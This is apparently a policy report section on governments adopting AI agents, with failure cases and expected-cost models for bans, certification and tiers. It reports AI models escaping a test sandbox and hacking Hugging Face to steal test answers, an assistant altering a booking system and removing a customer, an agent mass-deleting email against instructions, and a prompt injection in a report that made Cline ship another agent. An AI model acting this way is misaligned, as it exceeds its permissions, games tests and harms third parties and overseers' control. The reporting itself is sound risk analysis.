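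Robodebt was supposed to raise A$1.7 billion. SBS does not break down its total of A$2.4 billion, which may include refunds and cancelled debts that the government had no right to. Compensation is a clearer loss. The government paid about A$112 million under a first settlement. The second adds A$475 million for victims, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who ask for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

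### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency paid $47 million for MiDAS, which also searched six years of old claims for fraud. The state acknowledged that 93 percent of the fraud findings no person had reviewed were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state auditor found that the fraud finding did not stand in 92 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so the auditor's figure alone does not establish the error rate for everyone.

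The state seized wages and tax refunds from people it had accused, and some of them lost their homes or went bankrupt. Carr recounts that when lawyers asked for the evidence behind the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce any.

The $20 million settlement covers only about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The state's supreme court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2022). This excluded many people who had lost money earlier. The state had already refunded much of what it took, so the settlement mainly pays for harm beyond the lost money. The settlement is a poor measure of the total harm because most of that harm fell on people it doesn't cover.

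### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefits and demanded large repayments. Software was only part of the problem. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) reports that a risk-scoring algorithm could take nationality into account and that managers often disregarded staff who raised concerns. The rules were also harsh. BTW Media reports that a parent could lose the entire benefit for incomplete proof of childcare costs.

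By the end of 2025 the government had paid about €1.7 billion in compensation under its main scheme, an average of €40,418 per recognized parent. The rest of the €6.9 billion included spending on further damages, debt relief, payments to children and former partners, and the organization handling the claims, which had 1,889 full-time staff.

Even with that many staff, the organization could not keep up. Judges had set it 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them, nearly four in five. One route for claiming extra damages would have taken another 10 to 20 years to clear, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The government is now moving the parents on that route to faster ones.

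The government may also have paid many people it did not owe. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC that found at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. At the minimum payment of €30,000 each, that would total at least €600 million. The responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, called the report incorrect and incomplete.

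The dispute is over whether the authority asked parents for information before stopping their benefits. Many parents qualified for compensation because it apparently had not, but its mailing records suggest that it did write to many of them, and government auditors found those records reliable. Palmen replied that the records show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent responded. She has refused to reopen the cases, partly because doing so would distress parents who had been promised certainty. When a government can't reconstruct what happened in each case, it has to either pay some people who were not harmed or question the claims of some who were.

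### What carries over to agents

Robodebt's simple calculation would have been just as wrong if an advanced AI model had performed it. An agent might have done better, because it could have read a claimant's payslips and noticed the months without work. But better software would not have made the scheme lawful or softened the Dutch rule that could take away a whole benefit.

We also can't use these three cases to estimate how often automation fails. They are famous because they went badly, and governments run many other automated systems that work and so don't get investigated.

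The risk that one fault can harm many people before anyone stops it does carry over. A faulty system can harm everyone it covers, whereas an officer who misunderstands a rule harms only the people whose cases they handle. The cost of remedying the harm also carries over, since it depends on how many people were harmed and how good the records are, whatever kind of software was at fault.

An agent's mistakes could be harder to correct than those caused by a single rule. Once investigators understood income averaging, they could search for every debt that relied on it. If an agent misread a payslip in one case and overlooked a medical letter in another, there would be no common rule to search for, and someone might have to reread every file.

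### An AI tool that chose contracts to cancel

In early 2025 an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency wrote a program that used a language model to find Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts the government could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and the results. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often left out what the contractor was supposed to do. The program also made up contract values, listing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

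The tool marked more than 2,000 VA contracts as suitable for cancellation, and ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. It is unclear whether the VA would have cancelled these contracts without the tool, and nobody has published an estimate of the cost.

The program produced a list and could not cancel anything itself, so it was not an agent. The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should run his code and just do what it recommended. That advice is sensible, but it relies on reviewers to catch the errors. A reviewer who knows a contract can see at once that $34 million is wrong, but one with hundreds of unfamiliar contracts and little time may trust the number. An agent with permission to send termination notices could act without any review.

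### Agents that went wrong outside government

The best-documented agent failures so far happened outside government. The most serious was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which MeriTalk calls the first known cyberattack by autonomous AI.

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards loosened to measure their full ability. The test environment was not supposed to have internet access. Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) gives OpenAI's preliminary account. The models escaped through an undiscovered flaw in a service that the test had left open to them, then moved across OpenAI's research systems to a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, broke into its servers using stolen credentials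 and other unknown flaws, and took the test's solutions from a database.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its models as the source. By the company's account, the attacker carried out thousands of steps in one weekend, got into a few of its internal datasets and collected credentials for several services.

OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were trying to finish the test and did not set out to harm Hugging Face, though the event is commonly described as an agent going rogue, as in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). OpenAI's account should still concern an agency, because an agent with an ordinary task could also treat a security barrier as an obstacle.

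The attack is limited evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use, because an agency would normally keep a model's safeguards on and would not ask it to break into anything. It is stronger evidence that containment can fail. OpenAI knows its models better than any customer does, yet its barrier failed because the software enforcing it had an unknown flaw. An authorizing official who relies on a single network barrier takes a similar risk.

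Waterman, FedRAMP's director, said the incident had "unequivocally changed" cybersecurity and warned that companies that can't fix dangerous, exposed flaws within days should not sell to the government. He did not announce new enforcement or remove any provider. FedRAMP had already brought forward its stricter rules on vulnerabilities, under which providers should begin reducing the risk from the most serious exposed flaws within two or four days. Faster repairs would help against many attacks, but a provider can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about, and this attack involved thousands of actions in a weekend. Following the rules also wouldn't show whether a provider's own model might attack someone else, because the rules concern weaknesses in the provider's service.

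In a much smaller incident in Australia, closer to everyday government work, a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre responded by repeating the Five Eyes advice on low-risk tasks and human approval.

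The person who lost their place in the gym class had not chosen to use an agent, and might never have found out why the place disappeared. That harm was minor, but governments also keep waiting lists for things like public housing and surgery. An agency that refuses to use agents could still face this problem, because members of the public may send their own agents to its website. It would need a booking system that rejects forbidden changes, no matter who requests them.

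Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in February a director of AI safety at Meta told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. A mail system that required a person's approval for deletions would have blocked them, because it would not have relied on the model to interpret her instruction correctly.

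In the other case, an attacker hid a command in a report submitted to the developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant. An AI program that sorted such reports read it, and the attacker went on to add OpenClaw, another AI agent, to an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. An agency that had approved Cline could have acquired a second agent this way without assessing it.

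### A formula for the expected loss

An agency can estimate what an agent's mistakes will cost with four numbers:

*expected yearly loss = actions × failure rate × share not caught in time × average harm*

The table applies the formula to two jobs in a purchasing office. All the inputs are invented.

| | Sorting invoices | Changing suppliers' bank accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 2,000,000 | 10,000 |
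| Failure rate | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share not caught in time | 20% | 20% |
| Average harm | $40 | $4 million |
| Uncaught failures a year | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Expected yearly loss | $80,000 | $80,000 |

For sorting invoices, the average is a good guide. If the errors are independent, the office will have between about 1,900 and 2,100 uncaught errors in most years and lose between $76,000 and $84,000. It can compare that loss with the staff time the agent saves. It will also soon find out if its estimate was wrong, because errors happen every day.

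For bank accounts, the office will lose nothing in about 98 years out of 100, and in the other two it will usually lose $4 million. A reserve equal to the average annual loss, $80,000, would cover only 2 percent of that. The office can't learn much from experience, since it has a 90 percent chance of getting through its first five years without a loss. By then, its managers may believe that the agent is safe and remove some of the checks.

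The office can't easily verify the failure rate beforehand either. Even 30,000 test cases without a failure would only show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the rate in the table. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $800,000 a year. If the failures come from attackers, the rate also depends on how hard they try, and they will try harder as more money passes through the agent.

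A large government could treat such losses as a normal expense if they were independent. If 100 offices used similar agents, the government would expect two losses a year and could budget $8 million for them. But if all 100 agents run on the same model, one hidden command might work on all of them. The average loss could still be $8 million a year, but it would come from a 2 percent chance of losing $400 million at once.

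Small errors can also become expensive when they share a cause. Suppose a new model misreads an invoice format used in a tenth of the invoices. If nobody fixes the problem for a year and staff still catch only 80 percent of the errors, the remaining 40,000 will cost the office $1.6 million, 20 times the original estimate. In Robodebt, the same mistake similarly affected hundreds of thousands of people.

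The number for average harm should include the cost of correcting the mistake. If an agent wrongly withholds $2,000 from a claimant, and the agency spends $3,000 on hearing the appeal and reopening the file, the harm is at least $5,000. Harms such as a foreclosure or a family breakdown are better listed separately, outside the formula, because if the agency put a price on them, the total would depend mostly on the price it chose.

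The formula is still useful for comparing safeguards. If the payment system capped any loss from a changed account at $50,000, the expected loss in the second case would fall from $80,000 to at most $1,000 a year. The cap would limit the harm from each failure even if the office had badly underestimated the failure rate.

### Why early mistakes last

Robodebt had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, partly because officials gave misleading answers. According to Canberra Daily, Australia's anti-corruption watchdog found that in 2017 a deputy secretary misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. In the Netherlands, the ombudsman criticized the tax authority's treatment of a group of parents in 2017, but the cabinet did not decide to pay compensation until three years later.

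Replacing a system takes much longer than switching off its worst function. Michigan stopped MiDAS from deciding fraud cases by itself in 2015, but the agency still depended on the software from an outside company, Fast Enterprises, according to Bridge Michigan. By 2021 the system had "few if any defenders" in the state's administration (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits*, 2021). The state later hired Deloitte to build a replacement, which it hoped to have working by 2025. Dependence also made it hard for FedRAMP to refuse GCC High. An agency that adopts an agent can reduce this problem by making sure it can turn off each function separately and owns the records it would need to switch suppliers.

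An agency also loses the staff who know how to do the work. Suppose 40 benefits officers keep up with 400 new claims a day, and the office cuts half of the officers after an agent takes over much of their work. If the agent then has to be switched off for three months, the remaining 20 will fall behind by 200 claims a day and build up a backlog of about 12,600. Hiring more people won't help quickly if nobody has time to train them. Correcting old decisions needs experienced staff too. In the Netherlands, a quick first check missed 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later found to be victims, and the organization still struggles to hire senior lawyers.

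People with the least money and time are often the least able to make an agency notice its mistakes. Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the unemployment agency did not properly notify people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time. Some learned of accusations about claims that were years old. In InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, the lawyer who brought the main lawsuit worried that some of these people would never have a remedy.

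A low appeal rate can make a bad system look good. If an agent wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, 5 percent of the claimants appeal and 92 percent of those appeals succeed, appeals will reveal 46 of the errors and miss 954. To estimate how many it missed, the agency would have to check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a clear route for people to seek review of automated decisions, and a body with the power to audit them. It also recommended that the benefits agency consult frontline staff and respond to their feedback, since staff are likely to see a problem first. Another recommendation, to make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, is harder to apply to an agent. Robodebt's calculation could fit on a page, but reading an agent's instructions would not show experts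 how its model will interpret them. They would also need to run the agent on cases of their own choosing and examine a sample of its real decisions.

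## Comparing bans, certification and tiers by expected cost

A government that bans AI agents or reviews them slowly gives up their benefits, and one that admits them suffers some harm. A simple model can combine both losses and compare bans, certification and tiered approval over three years. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the dollar results are only illustrations. The model is more useful for showing which inputs change the ranking of the three regimes.

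### The model

Let *B* be the yearly benefit if agents do all the work they could usefully do, and let *H*, which is unknown, be the average yearly harm if the government admits all agents without screening. For *B*, this section uses $71.5 million, the earlier estimate of what a year's delay costs a government with 50,000 users. That estimate comes from chatbot trials, so the benefit from agents could be quite different.

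A ban brings no benefit and no harm. Certification keeps every agent out for 12 months, then admits them all after a test that stops half the harm. Tiers treat three kinds of work differently:

| Work | Share of benefit | Share of harm | Starts after | Harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 70% | 5% | 1 month | None |
| Medium-risk | 25% | 25% | 6 months | Half |
| High-risk | 5% | 70% | Never | All |

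Low-risk work runs for 35 of the 36 months and medium-risk work for 30. In millions of dollars, the net gains over three years are:

- **Ban:** 0
- **Certification:** 2 × 71.5 − 2 × 0.5*H* = 143 − *H*
- **Tiers:** (0.7 × 35/12 + 0.25 × 2.5) × 71.5 − (0.05 × 35/12 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 2.5) × *H* = 190.7 − 0.46*H*

If the government admitted everything immediately, it would gain 214.5 − 3*H*. That is the best choice when *H* is below about $9 million a year, because the harm is too small to justify any wait.

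Above that level, tiers beat certification at every value of *H* if staff sort the work correctly, because tiers bring more benefit and let through less than half as much harm. This result depends largely on the assumption that most of the benefit comes from safe work and most of the harm from a small amount of dangerous work. The assumption is plausible for an office where agents mostly look things up and occasionally pay someone, but it would be wrong for one that uses agents mainly to make payments.

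### Work in the wrong tier

Suppose staff wrongly put some high-risk work in the lowest tier, accounting for a share *m* of the harm they meant to bar. The work starts after a month with no screening, so it adds 0.7 × 35/12 × *mH*, or 2.04*mH*, to the harm. The table shows the net gain in millions of dollars, which is zero for a ban in every row.

| Yearly harm *H* | Certification | Tiers, no misfiling | Tiers, 20% misfiled | Tiers, 50% misfiled |
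|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 138 | 188 | 186 | 183 |
| 50 | 93 | 168 | 147 | 117 |
| 120 | 23 | 136 | 87 | 13 |
| 200 | −57 | 99 | 17 | −105 |
| 450 | −307 | −16 | −199 | −475 |

Tiers bring benefits sooner than certification, which gives them a $47.7 million advantage before counting harm. Certification can overcome that advantage only if it lets through less harm than tiers do, which requires 0.46 + 2.04*m* to be greater than 1, or *m* to be above about 27 percent.

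Even then, certification overtakes tiers only when *H* is large, and by that point a ban may be better than both. Certification beats a ban only while *H* is below $143 million. For certification to overtake tiers before *H* reaches that level, *m* has to be above about 43 percent. If half the barred harm is misfiled, for example, certification is the best of the three regimes when *H* is between about $99 million and $143 million. (These figures ignore the small benefit of the misfiled work. Counting it would raise 43 percent to 44.)

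The same limits apply if staff sort everything as planned but the "low-risk" work is more dangerous than they thought, because the comparison depends on how much harm ends up in the lowest tier, whatever the reason. A misfiling rate of 27 percent puts about 24 percent of all harm in that tier instead of the planned 5 percent.

No government has published a figure for *m*. Agencies have reasons to choose a lower tier than they should, so *m* may not be small. But the model assumes that nobody corrects a misfiled task for nearly three years. If audits found and removed each misfiled task after six months of use, misfiling would add only 0.35*mH*, and certification could not beat tiers at any value of *m*. An agency that isn't sure it can sort work correctly could therefore gain a lot by checking the sorting early and often.

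### When a ban is best

A ban has a lower expected cost than certification when *H* exceeds $143 million a year. It has a lower expected cost than tiered approval when *H* exceeds $416 million a year if everything is sorted correctly, or $220 million if 20 percent of the harm that should be barred is placed in the wrong tier.

The $416 million figure is too favourable to the ban because it assumes that the government keeps running a tier that loses money. Medium-risk work brings a quarter of the benefit and, after screening, an eighth of the harm. It stops being worthwhile when *H* reaches $143 million, so a sensible government would then bar it too. With correct sorting, low-risk work on its own would remain worthwhile until *H* reached about $1 billion.

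A complete ban is therefore best when the government can't tell safe work from dangerous work, or can't restrict an agent to approved work. It can also be best when the danger comes from the supplier and affects every task, as DHS argued about Kaspersky.

All the dollar thresholds rise and fall with *B*. If the benefit after paying for the tool is only $41 million a year, a ban beats certification when *H* is above $82 million. The misfiling thresholds of 27 and 43 percent stay the same.

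### Better tests and faster reviews

The case for tiers is much weaker if testing works well. If screening stops 90 percent of the harm instead of half, both for certification and for the medium-risk tier, certification yields 143 − 0.2*H* and beats a ban until *H* reaches $715 million. Certification can be the best regime even if only 3 percent of the barred harm is misfiled. If 10 percent is misfiled, it is best when *H* is between about $224 million and $715 million.

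The choice between certification and tiers thus depends on whether the government is better at testing agents or at sorting their tasks. Rystrøm and colleagues found no benchmark that met all their criteria for public-sector work, so there is little reason to assume a 90 percent reduction, and even a reduction of one half is a guess.

Even if certification took only one month and still stopped half the harm, it would beat correctly sorted tiers only when *H* was below about $18 million. Above that, the harm from admitting high-risk work exceeds the extra benefit. The whole process would probably take longer than a month.

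### Unsanctioned use

The model's score of zero for a ban assumes that everyone obeys it. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27 percent of government professionals use AI tools their organization has not sanctioned. According to KPMG (2025), half of the Canadian public servants who use AI at work rely on publicly available tools, while only 22 percent of public-sector organizations have adopted AI. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a survey of office workers in general, which found that 66 percent secretly use banned tools. These figures come from companies that sell technology or advice, and they measure how many people use AI, not how much work they do with it.

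Suppose 27 percent of the work goes ahead anyway, with the usual benefit and no screening, until the government approves an agent for it. A ban then yields $57.9 million − 0.81*H*, so it loses money whenever *H* is above $71.5 million. The same share of work goes ahead without approval during the first year of certification, and under tiers for as long as each kind of work is closed, but under a ban this continues for all three years. A ban therefore beats certification only when *H* is above about $227 million, up from $143 million, and beats correctly sorted tiers only when *H* is above about $556 million, up from $416 million.

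Butler argues that bans tend to make people hide their AI use instead of ending it. That is plausible for a chatbot on an employee's own phone. An agent that pays suppliers needs an account on the payment system, which the agency controls, so a ban on that use should be much harder to evade. A ban on agents that read email and documents is harder to enforce, because an employee can often connect one using their own login.

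### Review fees

The cost of a review matters little for a government-wide agent. Even the $3.7 million that one provider reported to GAO for FedRAMP's traditional process is small next to $143 million. But an agent built for one small office might be worth only $500,000 a year. Two years of use after certification would then be worth $1 million before subtracting the cost of any harm, which is too little to cover a $3 million review.

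Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note a similar effect in their model. Because testing has a fixed cost, some products are neither tested nor released. Certification in practice bans these products, even if they are harmless.

Tiers avoid much of this cost because low-risk work needs no full review, but staff have to sort tasks, set permissions and monitor the agents. When *H* is close to zero, tiers keep their cost advantage unless these duties cost over about $16 million a year more than certification. Small agencies would find these duties hardest because supervising one agent takes much of the same expertise as supervising 20.

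### Losses too rare to average

An expected harm of $50 million a year could come from thousands of small mistakes or from a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion. In the model, the government would gain an average of $168 million from correctly sorted tiers in both cases. In the second case, though, it would gain $191 million about 99.5 percent of the time and lose about $4.8 billion otherwise.

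An error in estimating that chance can also change the result a lot. If the true chance is 5 percent, *H* is $250 million, and tiers with 20 percent misfiling go from a gain of $147 million to a loss of $26 million. The misfiled *share* is also a poor measure if one task could cause nearly all of the loss, because the result then depends mostly on whether that task is in the right tier.

If no outside limit can cap the loss from such a task, the strongest argument for barring agents from it is that the government could not bear the loss, whatever the average cost. A government can bar agents from one task without banning them altogether, as long as the agents it admits have no way to perform that task.

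### Waiting when a choice cannot be undone

An agency can cancel an AI agent's password in minutes, but it can't recall leaked medical files, and it may need years to rebuild a team it has dismissed. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows that when a project could damage the environment irreversibly, uncertainty about the damage can reduce the project's expected net benefit and justify some restriction on it.

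In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) restated the argument with two periods. The decision-maker can act now, or wait and find out whether acting would be harmful. Suppose a benefits office is considering replacing its claims team with an agent, a decision it could not reverse. The switch would save $10 million in the first year. After that, there is an 80 percent chance that the agent works well and brings another $60 million, and a 20 percent chance that it causes losses of $100 million.

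- **Act now:** 10 + 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = $38 million
- **Wait a year and learn nothing:** 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = $28 million
- **Wait a year and learn which case is true:** 0.8 × 60 = $48 million

Acting now looks worthwhile, but waiting is worth $10 million more if the office learns the answer, because it can then avoid the bad case. The $20 million difference between the last two lines is the quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn before deciding. Even if the decision is irreversible, the office should act now if doing so would save more than $20 million in the first year.

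Waiting a year doesn't help the office if it learns nothing in that time. Much of FedRAMP's review of GCC High was this kind of wait. A ban without testing has the same weakness.

Some information also comes only from use. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out how much is there. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development, though not necessarily by much, but think research can usually reveal environmental damage without any development. Agents fall between these two cases. A laboratory can test whether an agent follows commands hidden in emails, but it probably can't show how officers will behave after six months of approving the agent's drafts.

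Economists who model AI adoption reach different conclusions partly because they disagree about how people learn about its risks. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about risks as time passes, and finds that gradual adoption is best. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that regulators learn from use, which favours faster adoption, especially if they can reverse it.

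In Gans's model, *b* is the benefit in each of two periods, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, *μ* the chance that it is, and *δ* the weight given to the second period. Full adoption at once is best if:

- adoption is reversible and *μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* ÷ (*d* + *δb*)
- adoption is irreversible and *μ* ≤ *b* ÷ ((1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*)

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the first denominator, but its payoff expression requires a plus.) If the damage would be four times the benefit and *δ* is 0.9, the limit is a 39 percent chance of harm for reversible adoption and 15 percent for irreversible adoption. An agency that keeps its old staff and records can therefore reasonably try an agent that is still too risky to adopt permanently.

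Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. The regulator first either allows release or requires a test on a limited group. If it requires a test, it uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release or withdraw the product. In their model, larger tests are more likely to be informative. If a test with 10,000 users were certain to be informative, one with 400 might have a 20 percent chance, depending on how quickly information grows with the number of users.

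*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyzes the policy closest to tiers that widen with evidence. It considers a regulator that can learn both by waiting and from use, and a firm that may know more than the regulator and care less about harm. The best policy is a cap on how far the technology can spread, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, setting it at the level it would choose for itself using only its own information. The paper proves that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee across everything the firm might know. If the number of possible levels is finite, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

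This supports gradual expansion, but not any particular set of tiers. The model measures only how widely a technology is used, but two equally widespread agents can differ greatly in danger if only one of them can read outsiders' messages and make payments. The model also treats a technology as either good or bad, while an agent may be good at one job and bad at another.

Evidence about an agent can become outdated when the vendor replaces the underlying AI model, which is a further problem for all these models of expected cost. Waiting for more evidence is worth less if that evidence won't apply to the agent the agency eventually installs.

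### Two kinds of error in drug approval

Drug regulators also have to decide with incomplete evidence. They can approve a drug that doesn't work and has side effects (a Type I error) or reject one that works (a Type II error). A stricter standard of proof reduces Type I errors but increases Type II errors, unless the regulator runs a larger trial, which takes longer.

Trials for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance of approving an ineffective drug. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the threshold that would minimize total expected harm to patients. It was 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual standard, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

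The difference comes from how much harm each error does. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used national data on death and disability to score disease severity from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of treatment scored 0.07. A patient with pancreatic cancer therefore loses far more from missing an effective drug than from taking a useless one. They also accounted for the harm of delay by adding a small loss for each extra patient in a trial of an effective drug. The best trial for pancreatic cancer had 1,027 patients in each group, compared with 2,414 for prostate cancer.

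The same reasoning gives a simple rule for an agent. If *p* is the chance that it is unsafe, the official should approve it when:

*p* < *cost of wrongly refusing ÷ (cost of wrongly refusing + cost of wrongly approving)*

Suppose it would cost $3 million to wrongly refuse an agent that sorts invoices and $1 million to wrongly approve it. An official should approve it if the chance that it is unsafe is below 75 percent. If an agent can change suppliers' bank accounts, a wrong approval might cost $40 million and a wrong refusal $1 million, so the limit falls to about 2.4 percent. A single pass mark would be too strict for the first agent or too lax for the second, which is an argument for tiers or for certifying each task separately.

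Health researchers have measured the burden of many diseases, but nobody has comparable data on wrong payments made or files leaked by AI agents. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed a 50 percent pre-trial chance that a drug works. Raising that to 60 percent for pancreatic cancer moved the best threshold from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. An official has even less basis for guessing the chance that a new agent is safe.

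The drug calculation assumes that patients respond independently, so a trial with many patients gives a reliable average. Copies of an agent that share a model do not behave independently, and attackers, unlike tumours, look for the cases that a test missed. A cancer patient also faces both the risk of the drug and the risk of going without it, whereas an agency may keep the savings from an agent while claimants are harmed by its mistakes. An official who counted only the agency's own costs would therefore approve too many agents.

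Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that drug approval need not be a yes-or-no decision, and they cite proposals to approve drugs in stages, which would be close to tiered authorization. But unlike a drug regulator, who can expect the same molecule at every stage, an agency can't count on the AI model staying the same.
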